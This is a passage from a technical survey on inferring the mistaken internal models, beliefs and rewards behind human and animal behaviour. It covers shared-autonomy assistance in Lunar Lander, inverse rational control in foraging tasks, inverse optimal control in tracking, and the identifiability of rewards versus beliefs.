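Some errors in the assumed goals do little harm. Suppose the experimenter assumes that the traveller values A 3 more than B, when the true difference is 1.73. From 80% left turns, they infer a belief of 0.73 instead of 0.9. Suppose new places then replace A and B at the same fork, and the experimenter uses this belief to infer what the traveller wants. They overestimate every reward difference by a factor of 1.73, but still rank the places correctly. If they instead assume the right size of difference but the wrong preferred place, they infer a belief of 0.1 and later get every preference backwards.

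*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* also tried learning the reward and the dynamics together, and this worked almost as well as knowing the reward. Across 20 sets of grid-world data, the average value was 115.4 when the reward was learned and 115.7 when it was known. However, the method penalised departures from an initial guess at the reward, and that guess already gave the goal its true value of 10 and every other cell zero. The method still had to learn the smaller penalties along the way, but it was given the expert's goal at the start.

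The believed dynamics also had to be simple. Reddy and colleagues say that they used at most seven parameters in continuous tasks, although the steering task has eight. They also say that larger models would need better restrictions than the two they proposed. In the steering task they could check the estimate against a belief they had programmed, but they had no known belief to check it against for the twelve people who played a moon-landing game.

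## Since 2018: remote control that corrects for the user's mistaken physics

If a machine has a model of what a person expects a command to do, it can try to produce that result. Suppose a pilot is steering a spacecraft by remote control. The craft is moving at 3 m/s, and the pilot gives one unit of thrust, expecting it to add 1 m/s. One unit actually adds 2 m/s, so carrying out the command as given would bring the craft to 5 m/s instead of the expected 4. A system that corrects for the mistake can apply half a unit and bring the craft to 4 m/s. This doesn't require information about where the pilot wants to go.

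Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine control a device together. The system first estimates the user's internal model from tasks with known goals. It then uses that model to infer which state the user expects each command to produce, and issues the command that actually produces that state.

### Choosing the command

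People may expect several outcomes with different probabilities, so the rule compares whole distributions:

```
Action sent = the action a that minimises  D( T_bel(·|s, a_user) ‖ T(·|s, a) )

where         D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_s' P(s') · log( P(s') / Q(s') )
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts outcomes that follow P. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite when an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q. Here P is the distribution of outcomes the user expects from their command, and Q is the distribution a candidate action would really produce. The divergence is an average over the outcomes the user expects, so the rule mainly avoids actions that make those outcomes unlikely.

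At the fork with the swapped signposts, a traveller who turns left expects to reach A with probability 0.9. Left actually leads to A with probability 0.1, and right with probability 0.9. The divergence between the expected and actual outcomes is 0.9·log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76 for left and zero for right, so the system sends the traveller right. With this correction, someone who chooses left 80% of the time reaches A on 74% of trips instead of 26%.

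For a quantity like speed, suppose both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. The divergence is then the squared distance between their centres, divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.5 m/s, the divergence is (5−4)²/0.5 = 2 for the full unit of thrust and zero for the half unit. The rule therefore picks the action whose result is closest to the expected one.

The closest available action can still be a bad one. If the thruster is either on or off and a burst really adds 3 m/s, firing it overshoots the expected speed by 2 m/s, while doing nothing falls only 1 m/s short. Because the rule compares outcomes only one step ahead, it never fires the thruster, however often the pilot asks. The rule also needs the true dynamics and a good estimate of the pilot's belief; if the pilot was right about the thrust, the system will halve a correct command.

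Reddy and colleagues first tested transfer on their simulated users. With transfer, the simulated user that ignored inertia tended to go straight to the target.

### The moon-landing study

In the video game Lunar Lander, the player has to set a craft down between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The six actions combine left, right or no side thrust with the main engine on or off. The flags can stand at nine sites, which gives nine tasks with known goals. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 attempts, then made 45 attempts with transfer and 45 without. Reddy and colleagues balanced the order across participants so that practice would not favour either condition.

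To estimate what players believed, the computer tested 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters to find physics under which their unassisted play would have been closer to optimal. Game speed mattered much more than the other six parameters, and the best fit was a game slower than the real one. A slower game also has weaker forces, which is consistent with how players kept hitting the ground as though they underestimated gravity.

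With transfer, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). Differences this consistent would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such studies. Players also rated statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
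| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". So players felt that the craft did more of what they meant, which is the aim of transfer. The help was still far from perfect, since players who had it still tended to report crashing.

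The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players switched between actions 84 times per minute, up from 18. Reddy and colleagues think this faster switching helped players keep the craft stable. The system may have caused some of the switching, because with transfer it determines which thrusters fire.

### Do better landings confirm the belief?

Nobody can observe a person's internal model directly, so Reddy and colleagues treated the better landings as evidence for their estimate of it. This evidence is indirect, because the same assistance could also help people whose beliefs about the physics were correct.

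The correction may help simply by slowing the craft down. Suppose that a falling craft gains 2 m/s per step with the engine off and loses 0.5 m/s with it on, and that the system models the player as believing the game runs at a quarter of its real speed. In that model, a player who presses nothing expects a gain of 0.5 m/s. Leaving the engine off would miss this by 1.5 m/s and firing it by only 1 m/s, so the system fires the engine. It would do the same for an expert who had let the craft fall on purpose.

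Slow reactions are another explanation. A late command does less harm in a slower game, so a player who understands the physics but reacts late could look like someone who believes the game is slow. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated such a player in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They made a nearly optimal player repeat its last action with probability 0.85 at each of the game's 50 steps per second, so it could change its action only about every 0.13 seconds. Its success rate fell from 72% to 15% and its crash rate rose from 3% to 75%, although it had no false belief about physics.

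The estimate also depends on the assumed reward function, which penalised speed and tilt throughout the flight. Someone who doesn't mind going fast will brake less than is optimal under this reward function, and so will someone who thinks the craft is slower than it is.

All twelve players seem to have had the same problem. Some played with the correction first, before the system had recorded any of their unassisted attempts, so Reddy and colleagues used a model fitted to earlier participants. When they later fitted a model to each player's own attempts, it was the same as the earlier one. A shared misconception about the physics could explain this, but so could the ordinary limits of human reaction time.

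The other 2018 study shows that assistance can help without modeling the player's beliefs. It trained an automatic copilot by trial and error, with rewards for slow, level flight and for successful landings. The copilot scores each available action, rules out those scoring less than 40% of the way from the worst score to the best, and takes the remaining action most like the player's. It can't see the flags, so it has to infer which way to go from the player's commands.

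Twelve people again landed more often (F(1,11) = 165.0) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 260.0) with this help, and the actions again switched faster. These figures don't show which method is better, because the game in the copilot study had sturdier landing legs. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), a copilot that nudges commands towards those of expert players also significantly improved people's success rate on a version of the game. It too didn't estimate what people believed.

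Several further tests could separate a false belief from the other explanations:

| Test | Result if players have a false belief | Result if another explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the craft by 30% with an automatic brake that has no user model | Transfer works better than the brake | The brake works as well (slowing is enough) |
| Let the game wait for each command | The estimated game speed stays low | The estimate rises towards the real speed (slow reactions) |
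| Stop the game and ask players where the craft will be in a second | Their answers fit the slower game | Their answers fit the real game (slow reactions or different priorities) |
| Train players on a faster game, then return to the normal one | The estimate is too fast, and transfer speeds the craft up | The estimate is still too slow (slow reactions) |

The last test resembles the force-field experiments, in which researchers created the false expectation themselves. The third test is the most direct, but people may use one model to fly and another to answer questions. A placebo would also make the questionnaire more convincing. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), participants flew Lunar Lander with a real copilot and with a placebo, without knowing which was which, and all of them preferred the real one.

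### Inferring the goal instead

Most shared autonomy systems try to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, describe the common "predict-and-blend" approach, which updates a belief w(g) about each candidate goal g and then mixes the user's command with the robot's own:

```
w_new(g) ∝ P(a_user | s, g) · w_old(g)
a_sent   = α·a_robot + (1−α)·a_user
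```

A robot that is more confident about the goal can use a larger α and take over more of the movement. This approach needs a list of goals and a rule for how people act when pursuing each one. Fu and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats a command as more likely if it points the same way as the robot's own action for that goal. The approach usually has no separate model of what people believe their commands do.

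This can go wrong when the user has the controls backwards. Suppose there is a cup on a robot arm's left and a plate on its right. The user wants the cup, but pushes the joystick right because they think this moves the arm left. The robot expects such a push 80% of the time from someone who wants the plate and 20% of the time from someone who wants the cup. If it starts with even odds, three pushes raise its estimated probability that the user wants the plate to 98.5%. A robot using transfer, with a correct estimate of the user's belief, would move the arm left at the first push.

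Goal inference works better when the pilot is wrong about the size of an effect. A pilot who thinks thrust is half as strong as it is will still steer towards the right flags, and once the system has identified them, it can do the difficult part of the landing itself. Transfer leaves all the planning to the pilot, so it doesn't help someone with accurate beliefs and a bad plan, but it can help someone reach a goal that isn't on a list of candidates. The two methods could also be combined by using T_bel in the soft-optimal choice rule to compute P(a_user | s, g).

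Another safeguard is to use evidence about the goal that depends less on the controls. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) combines joystick movements with eye tracking. This helps because people who misunderstand a joystick still tend to look at the object they want. The robot's share of control depends on the entropy of its belief about six possible objects, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. If one object has probability 0.95 and the others have 0.01 each, the scaled entropy is 0.16. The system gives a weight of 0.16 to following the operator's position commands and 0.84 to moving towards the likely objects. In a study with 20 people, the system cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% compared with two other methods.

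### Correcting what the user sees

Reddy's dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), covers two kinds of user error. If the user has a wrong belief about the dynamics, the assistant changes their actions, and if they misread the situation, it changes what they observe. A pilot who understands thrust perfectly can still crash because of the second error, by misjudging how far the craft is tilting.

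In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) developed the second kind of help. The system estimates the true state, predicts what the user would believe after seeing each possible display, and shows the one that would bring the user's belief closest to its own. If a pilot reads every tilt as half its size, the display should show a 10° tilt as 20°. The user keeps full control of the actions. The system doesn't need to know the user's current goal, but it uses earlier tasks, whose goals the user has revealed, to learn how they read the display.

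Twelve people tested this on a simplified Lunar Lander task, in which players tended to land at an unsafe angle. The system learned to exaggerate an on-screen tilt indicator by a different amount for each player, and the craft flew more level (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). Everyone played without help first, so practice may have contributed, although performance changed little until the help began and then improved sharply. An exaggerated indicator also makes small tilts easier to notice, which might help someone who judges tilt correctly but reacts late.

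Correcting for a player's belief that the game runs slower than it does and correcting for a misread tilt can both help in much the same game. A copilot with no model of the player's mistake also helps, so better play alone isn't enough to show which account of the mistake is right.

Players of a driving game in the same study acted as if they believed something they knew was false. The video froze for a quarter of a second at a time, and they steered as though it were live even though they could clearly tell that it was delayed. When the system replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of the current one, they drove much better (F(1,11) = 41.01). An observer who saw only their steering might wrongly conclude that they didn't know about the delay.

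### What recent systems assume about their users

The shared autonomy systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly model the user's goals or habits. *SAPS* (2026) says that classical methods infer intent and divide control between person and machine, while newer ones use learned policies and generative models. Fu and colleagues use a large language model to suggest goals as the scene changes. For example, it may suggest "put food in the oven" once the oven is open. If the user's commands fit none of the suggestions, the robot returns full control to the user. Twelve people spent less time steering the robot with this system than with the alternatives, but the system still assumes that users know what the joystick does.

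Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, model what the user does but not why. From less than five minutes of recorded control, they build a simulated user that replays short stretches of real commands, then train a copilot in simulation to correct them. In a study with sixteen people, the copilot improved success on tasks such as meshing gears and threading a nut. The recorded commands include any errors caused by the user's false beliefs, so the copilot can learn to correct those errors on the same tasks. But the simulated user can't be used to predict what the person would do on a new task, whereas an accurate estimate of their internal model could. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people behave the same way with help as without it.

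Some recent work models people's beliefs about things other than physics. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, estimate what a person believes about the current state of a household. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with users who can't tell which goal the robot has inferred, and has the robot show this through the way it moves. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, come closer by scoring how far people misunderstand the way a robot learns. They calculate the score from what people say they are trying to teach, and use it to give them feedback.

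Methods more closely related to transfer change the controls or teach the user. *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control* (2020) learns how people expect the robot to move in response to each joystick movement, and redesigns the mapping to match. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) has the robot teach people its real dynamics, though the paper notes that the experimenters had no access to anyone's true internal model.

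Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, raises the same difficulty for any device that tries to match its operator's predictions. She also found in simulations that a controller rewarded only for reducing mismatch can succeed by withholding feedback, because an operator who sees and feels nothing can't notice a discrepancy. Transfer avoids this second problem because it changes only the command, but it still depends on an estimate of the user's predictions that nobody can check directly.

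## Since 2018: inferring subjective world models of animals and people in sensorimotor tasks

People playing Lunar Lander can see where their craft is, but an animal looking for food usually can't see which places hold any, so it acts on a guess that changes as it looks around. Since 2018, several groups have developed methods that infer this changing guess, the internal model behind it, and the rewards the animal seeks.

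### Acting on a hidden state

*Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes a simple task in which only one of two feeding sites is active at a time, and the active site doesn't give a reward on every attempt. After each attempt, the active site may switch. A single reward proves that the site was active, so ten in a row prove no more than one. A failure is weaker evidence, because the animal may just have been unlucky.

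Suppose that the active site pays out 80% of the time and that the sites switch after 10% of attempts. The table gives the probability that the animal's current site will be active on its next attempt, for one animal that knows the payout rate and another that thinks it is 50%:

| Latest results | Animal that believes 80% | Animal that believes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A reward | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Then one failure | 0.61 | 0.75 |
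| Then a second failure | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Then a third failure | 0.16 | 0.43 |

If walking takes no effort, the first animal should leave after two failures and the second after three. But an animal that knows the true rate might also stay for a third failure if it finds walking tiring.

Researchers call a task like this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The probabilities that the animal gives to the possible states make up its belief state, b. After taking action a and observing o, an ideal reasoner updates it like this:

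```
b_new(s')  ∝  O(o|s') · Σ_s T_bel(s'|s,a) · b(s)
```

O(o|s') is the probability the animal assigns to observation o in state s'. The animal can then plan as if b were an ordinary visible state, so the soft Bellman equations still apply with b in place of s. The internal model T_bel now also affects what the animal thinks is currently true, in addition to what it expects its actions to do.

### Inverse rational control

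SERD and inverse soft Q-learning both assume that the person sees the state. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) dropped this assumption. Its agent knows the structure of the task but may have the wrong values for the task's parameters, and it acts almost optimally given those values. The observer looks for the parameters and rewards that make the agent's recorded actions most likely. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt (2021), in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, that he calls such an agent "rational", meaning optimal for the wrong model.

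In their test task, food appears and disappears at random in two closed boxes. Each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours make food more likely. The agent can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle, or press a button to open the box it is at. Wu and colleagues gave a simulated agent false beliefs about the chances of change at each step:

| | True chance | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
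| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

After opening box 1, the agent knows that it is empty. If we ignore the colours, the agent overestimates the probability that the box holds food four steps later, putting it at 0.51 when the true figure is 0.44. After a long wait, it underestimates the probability, with its estimate levelling off at 0.67 and the true figure at 0.75.

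The agent valued food at 1, pressing the button at −0.3, each of the two steps between the boxes at −0.2, and resting in the middle at 0.2. The observer had to estimate these values along with the agent's beliefs.

To do this, Wu and colleagues used expectation maximisation, as Golub and colleagues had for their monkeys' predictions. They divided each belief into a limited number of levels and let it drift at random between neighbouring levels, so even an observer who sees every colour and reward can't calculate the agent's belief exactly. Each round adjusts the estimated numbers to raise two sums, averaged over the beliefs the agent may have held:

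```
Σ_t log π(a_t | b_t)                     depends on the internal model and the rewards
Σ_t log P(b_t+1 | b_t, a_t, o_t+1)       depends on the internal model
```

These sums resemble the action and transition terms in SERD, but SERD's transition term uses recorded moves. Nobody records the beliefs here, so the second sum adds no separate evidence about the internal model. The observer learns about that model only from how the agent acts on what it sees.

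The method approximately recovered the simulated agent's parameters from 5,000 steps. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated agent did, which should make it open the boxes more often. A higher penalty for pressing the button offset this effect. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with more data.

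They then ran a second simulated agent with the fitted numbers. It chose each action about as often as the first, divided its time between the three places in the same way, and waited similar lengths of time between button presses. This confirms that the fit captures the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the fitted beliefs and costs are correct, since the two agents behaved almost identically even though their beliefs and costs differed somewhat.

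### Looking for the belief in neural activity

If neuroscientists can infer what an animal believes at each moment, they can look for that belief in its brain. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) presents a method for this and tests it on a foraging task, using simulated agents for both the behaviour and the neural activity. The method recovered the agents' internal models, their rewards, and the way their neural activity carried a belief from one step to the next.

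In a Baylor College of Medicine article, *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow explains that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representation of them change in parallel, the researchers can be more confident that the model captures the brain's computations.

That comparison could expose a badly wrong model, but it might miss a modest error in the rates. Over the first eight steps after box 1 is opened, the beliefs implied by the true rates and by the agent's false ones have a correlation of 0.99 (again ignoring the colours), so neural activity that tracks one will track the other almost as well. Researchers also have to assume how neurons represent a belief. As Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt, they might represent a probability, its logarithm or a set of samples.

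In the same 2021 interview, he said that his group was applying inverse rational control to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, but had not got far enough to compare them. He and Schrater later co-wrote *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024), a study of neural activity in macaques as they foraged.

### One controller for many possible worlds

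The two-box method divides beliefs into levels and solves the planning problem again whenever the guess at the agent's numbers changes. This becomes impractical when position, speed and action can all take any value. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore did the planning in advance:

```
Train once:    action = controller(belief, θ), with a new θ in every practice episode
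Then search:   find the θ for which the controller best reproduces the recorded actions
```

Here θ stands for all the numbers in the agent's internal model and reward function. The controller is a neural network that takes θ as an input, so a single network learns to act under every combination of beliefs and rewards in the chosen range. Trying another θ during the search requires changing only the input, not retraining the network.

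The observer knows less here than in the two-box task because the animal's senses add their own noise, so two animals in the same place may perceive different things. Kwon and colleagues draw 50 sequences of sensations the animal might have had, work out the beliefs each would produce, and average over them. They represent a belief as a best estimate and its uncertainty, and update both at each step with an extended Kalman filter.

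The method was tested on a task called "catching fireflies". A target blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual world and vanishes. The player steers to where it was and earns a reward for stopping close enough. The ground's texture shows how fast the player is moving, but there are no landmarks, so the player has to track their position by adding up their own movements. With 500 simulated fireflies, each taking about 5 to 15 steps, the method's estimates closely matched the true values.

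The simulated agents matched the method's assumptions. With a real animal, any weakness in the controller could distort the estimates. If it steers badly for some values of θ, the search may move away from those values even when they describe the animal correctly.

### Why people go past the firefly

Monkeys and people have both played the firefly game, and their mistakes are a real example of behavior that could be explained by a false belief or by something else. In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration* (2018), Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that people generally travelled beyond the target. They might do this because they expect to be moving slowly and so underestimate their speed, or because they judge speed correctly but have a leaky memory and lose part of the distance they have already added up.

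*Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* gives a formula for the leak. With no other error, someone who has travelled a distance d feels they have travelled (1 − exp(−αd))/α, where α is the rate of the leak. Suppose one person underestimates their speed by 20% and another has a leak of 0.093 per metre:

| Distance to target | Where the first person stops (false speed) | Where the second person stops (leak) |
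|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 2.2 m |
| 4 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 8 m | 10.0 m | 14.6 m |

An experiment would need targets at several distances, not just 4 metres, to tell these people apart. The prediction also depends on which distance estimate leaks. If a person keeps track of the distance still to go instead of the distance covered, the same leak would make the target seem closer than it is, and they would stop after 3.4 metres when the target is at 4.

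Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that an expectation of slow speed explained people's errors better than leaky integration did. A later study from the same group, *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, describes this as a "drastic effect" of false expectations about self-motion.

In the later study, the joystick controlled speed in some trials and acceleration in others, where the player had to brake to stop. The control changed at random, and players could see their motion, feel it through a moving platform, or both. In every condition they failed to adapt fully, and a biased estimate of the control dynamics explained their errors well. Reddy and colleagues had programmed a simulated user to ignore inertia, and these real players made a related mistake despite continuous feedback about their movement.

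### Following a moving target

A second line of work starts from a special case that researchers can solve exactly. In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, the state x changes by a linear rule, noise follows a bell curve, and costs grow with the square of an error or an action u:

```
What happens:      x(t) = A·x(t−1) + B·u(t−1) + noise
What is seen:      y(t) = C·x(t) + noise
What is costly:    Σ_t [ x(t)ᵀ·Q·x(t) + u(t)ᵀ·R·u(t) ]
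```

Q sets the penalty for being off target, and R sets the penalty for effort. The best strategy is to estimate x with a Kalman filter and make each action proportional to the estimate. A person with a false internal model follows the same strategy but assumes the wrong A or the wrong amount of noise.

Golub and colleagues could record their monkeys' neural commands, but in most experiments the observer sees only the movement, x, and not the person's sensations, estimates or commands. The observer can still calculate how likely the movement was by updating a probability distribution over the person's current estimate after each observed step. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, extended this approach to noise that grows with the size of the signal, as it does in human movement.

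Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied the linear version to people following a blurred blob with a mouse. The blob took random steps, so its last move said nothing about its next one. They compared four models, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Uncertainty about where the target is |
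| Optimal actor | Uncertainty about the cursor, and variable movements |
| Bounded actor | A cost of effort |
| Subjective actor | A possibly false belief about how the target moves |

The subjective actor predicted the tracking best for all three participants, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. According to the fit, two participants believed that the blob had a velocity that carried over from one moment to the next. If it jumped right, they expected it to keep going and moved the cursor too far. Tracking simulated with the subjective actor also matched the timing of people's responses better than tracking simulated with the Kalman filter, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.61.

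The same model fit best for two of three people who followed a target with a finger, but the bounded actor model, in which the person knows how the target moves, fit the third better. The first model also fit best when one person, two macaques and a marmoset followed a moving pattern with their eyes.

These comparisons show that the other three models fail to capture something in the tracking, but a false belief is only one possible explanation. The models include the cursor's position but not its velocity. A real hand has momentum, and someone who is slow to stop it will also overshoot. Since the subjective actor includes only the target's velocity, the fit could attribute this overshoot to a belief about the target. Straub and Rothkopf say that a difference between the fitted and true models may come from perception, thinking or limits on planning.

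### When a cost looks like poor eyesight

Straub and Rothkopf also tested what happens when a model leaves out a factor that affects behavior. They simulated people who disliked effort and whose movements varied somewhat, then fitted all four models. The two models with no effort cost overestimated how poorly these people saw the target, because someone who follows slowly to save effort moves like someone who is unsure where the target is. The Kalman filter, which also leaves out movement variability, had the largest error.

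The human participants had also done a standard vision test, in which they saw two blobs in succession and judged their positions. This gave an independent measure of their visual uncertainty. The subjective actor's estimates were closer to the test results than the Kalman filter's, but still too high. The 2022 article put the average ratio of the subjective actor's estimate to the test result at 1.20 for five of the six levels of contrast. In a 2024 correction, Straub and Rothkopf reported that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided, and that the true ratio was 2.39. The Kalman filter's ratio rose from 1.73 to 3.46, so the ranking of the models didn't change. The remaining discrepancy may arise because the two tasks make different demands on attention and memory, or because the model still lacks a cost or a source of error.

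The reverse mistake is possible too. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent crossing a room with a light on one side. The agent's error in judging its position has a standard deviation of 0.2 times its distance from the light, so it is 1.0 at a distance of 5 and 0.2 at a distance of 1. A good strategy is to go towards the light first, to judge its position more accurately, and then go to the target. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent approaches the light because it likes it.

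From 100 simulated paths, a standard method that ignores the agent's uncertainty concluded that the agent liked the light. The new method, which tracks the agent's beliefs, inferred almost no liking for the light and roughly the right amount of uncertainty. Variation between the paths helps distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that sees poorly in the dark wanders there, while one that sees well and simply likes the light would not.

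Straub and colleagues also simulated arm movements, navigation and two balancing tasks, with 100 sets of costs and noise levels for each. Their method's typical error was between 11% and 41%, compared with 93% to 382% for the standard method. The agents in these tests knew the true dynamics. The method can in principle also estimate an agent's false beliefs about the dynamics, but Straub and colleagues warn that with many unknowns, different explanations may fit equally well and the search may stop at a poor one.

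### Faster methods

Some recent work speeds up the inference by keeping the dynamics fixed. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) avoids solving the control problem again for each candidate cost function. It turns the search into a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to noisy recordings.

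Both methods assume that the agent acts on the true dynamics and that the observer knows them, so they recover only costs. Even the costs can be ambiguous. In an example from the 2025 paper, the agent's best policy is to do nothing, whether effort costs a² or a⁴. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) estimates the system and the controller together, which is harder.

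Other researchers are moving towards more natural behaviour. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, discusses experiments in which people watch two places for brief events and learn how long the events tend to last. Where they look next depends more on what they currently expect than on anything in the picture. The review argues that models of this kind can increasingly handle such behaviour.

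### If the agent isn't optimal

All the methods here that estimate a false internal model assume that the agent plans well with it. When asked whether we can assume that agents behave rationally, Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt, "No, we cannot assume that agents behave rationally, but we often do!" He added that behaviour that looks irrational may come from a false model, or may be the best that an animal with only 100 neurons can do.

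In the two-box task, suppose an animal that plans only one step ahead has just emptied box 1 and correctly believes that box 2 holds food with probability 0.9. Walking there carries a penalty of 0.4 and pressing the button a penalty of 0.3, so the trip has an average net reward of 0.2. The animal stays where it is because the first step brings a penalty and no food. If we ignore resting and later visits, an observer who assumes full planning could mistake this for laziness, with a walking penalty above 0.6, or for pessimism, with a believed chance of food below 0.7.

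The recovery tests on simulated agents can't reveal this error, because the agents planned as the observer assumed. The tests do show that the calculations work and roughly how much data they need. For example, with two minutes of simulated tracking, Straub and Rothkopf could estimate visual uncertainty to between about 20% below and 30% above the true value. The tests with a missing effort cost and with the light are more informative about real animals, because the fitted model is wrong in a known way. A similar test for planning would simulate animals that know the true rates but plan only a step or two ahead, and check which false beliefs the method infers.

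Another option is to build the limit into the model. In *Frugal inference for control*, published in 2025, the agent knows exactly how the world works but pays for information:

```
total cost = distance from the goal + effort + C · (information the belief holds about the state)
```

When C is high, it can be best to keep only a rough idea of the state. Rawat and Rust describe a related model from economics, in which people first choose what to pay attention to, weighing the effort it takes, and then act on what they notice. A forager in either model might ignore the colours on the boxes because reading them takes effort. Inverse rational control doesn't account for this effort, so using it would tend to lead to the conclusion that the forager thinks the colours reveal little about the food.

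Behaviour other than choices, such as eye movements, can help separate these explanations. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* reports that monkeys in the firefly task follow the target with their eyes while it is visible. After it vanishes, their eyes continue along the correct path for a while, then gradually drift away from it. Gaze can therefore roughly indicate where a monkey thinks the target is. If a monkey stops short but is still looking further ahead, it probably knows that it hasn't arrived and doesn't think the rest of the trip is worth the effort. If it is looking at the ground where it stopped, it more likely believes that it has reached the target.

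## Since 2017: which data can separate mistaken dynamics from rewards

A monkey's gaze gives an observer information that its steering doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer needs some extra evidence or assumption of this kind to infer a person's rewards from their behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any false beliefs and bad habits. Any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

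Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favors such a planner, even though it sounds absurd. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, and that each action they take is its own reward. A realistic account of someone's biases takes longer to write down. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account gives a person who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, which takes hardly any longer to describe. The argument depends on how we measure simplicity, and they concede that it fails for some contrived programming languages.

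Believed dynamics are only one part of a planner, so an observer who assumes soft-optimal choice has fewer explanations to consider. But at the fork, reversing both the traveller's belief and their preference gives an equally simple explanation of the same choices, so the observer still can't tell which explanation is right.

### Three people with the same joystick

The same ambiguity arises when people steer. Suppose a cursor is x centimetres from its target, and a person believes that a push of u on the joystick moves it by b·u. They want the cursor near the target but dislike effort, so they choose u to minimise:

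```
(x + b·u)² + c·u²

Setting the derivative to zero:   2b(x + b·u) + 2c·u = 0
Best push:                        u = −k·x,   where k = b / (b² + c)
```

Here c is how much the person minds effort. The pushes reveal only the gain k, which is one number that depends on two unknowns.

The joystick really moves the cursor 1 cm per unit. Ana knows this (b = 1) and has an effort cost of c = 1. Ben thinks the joystick is half as strong as it is (b = 0.5), Cal thinks it is one and a half times as strong (b = 1.5), and both have an effort cost of 0.75. All three have a gain of 0.5, so when the cursor is 10 cm off they all push 5 units back. Their gains can differ once an experimenter changes something:

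| What the experimenter does | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Cal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubles the cost of effort | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Doubles the joystick's effect and tells them | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Doubles the joystick's effect secretly (first push) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leaves the joystick alone and trains them until b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

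Doubling the penalty on effort separates all three, because it changes the reward by a known factor without changing the belief. If k₁ and k₂ are the gains before and after the doubling, then b = 2/k₁ − 1/k₂. For Ana, b = 4 − 3 = 1.

The experimenter could double the cost with a spring about 1.41 times as stiff, provided that people's dislike of effort grows with the square of the force. If the new spring raised Ana's cost by only half, her gain would be 0.40 and she would look like Cal. The experimenter could detect the error with a third, even stiffer spring. If it again raised her cost by half, her gain would be 0.31, while an observer who mistook her for Cal and thought the cost had doubled twice would expect 0.29. Detecting such a small difference would require precise measurements.

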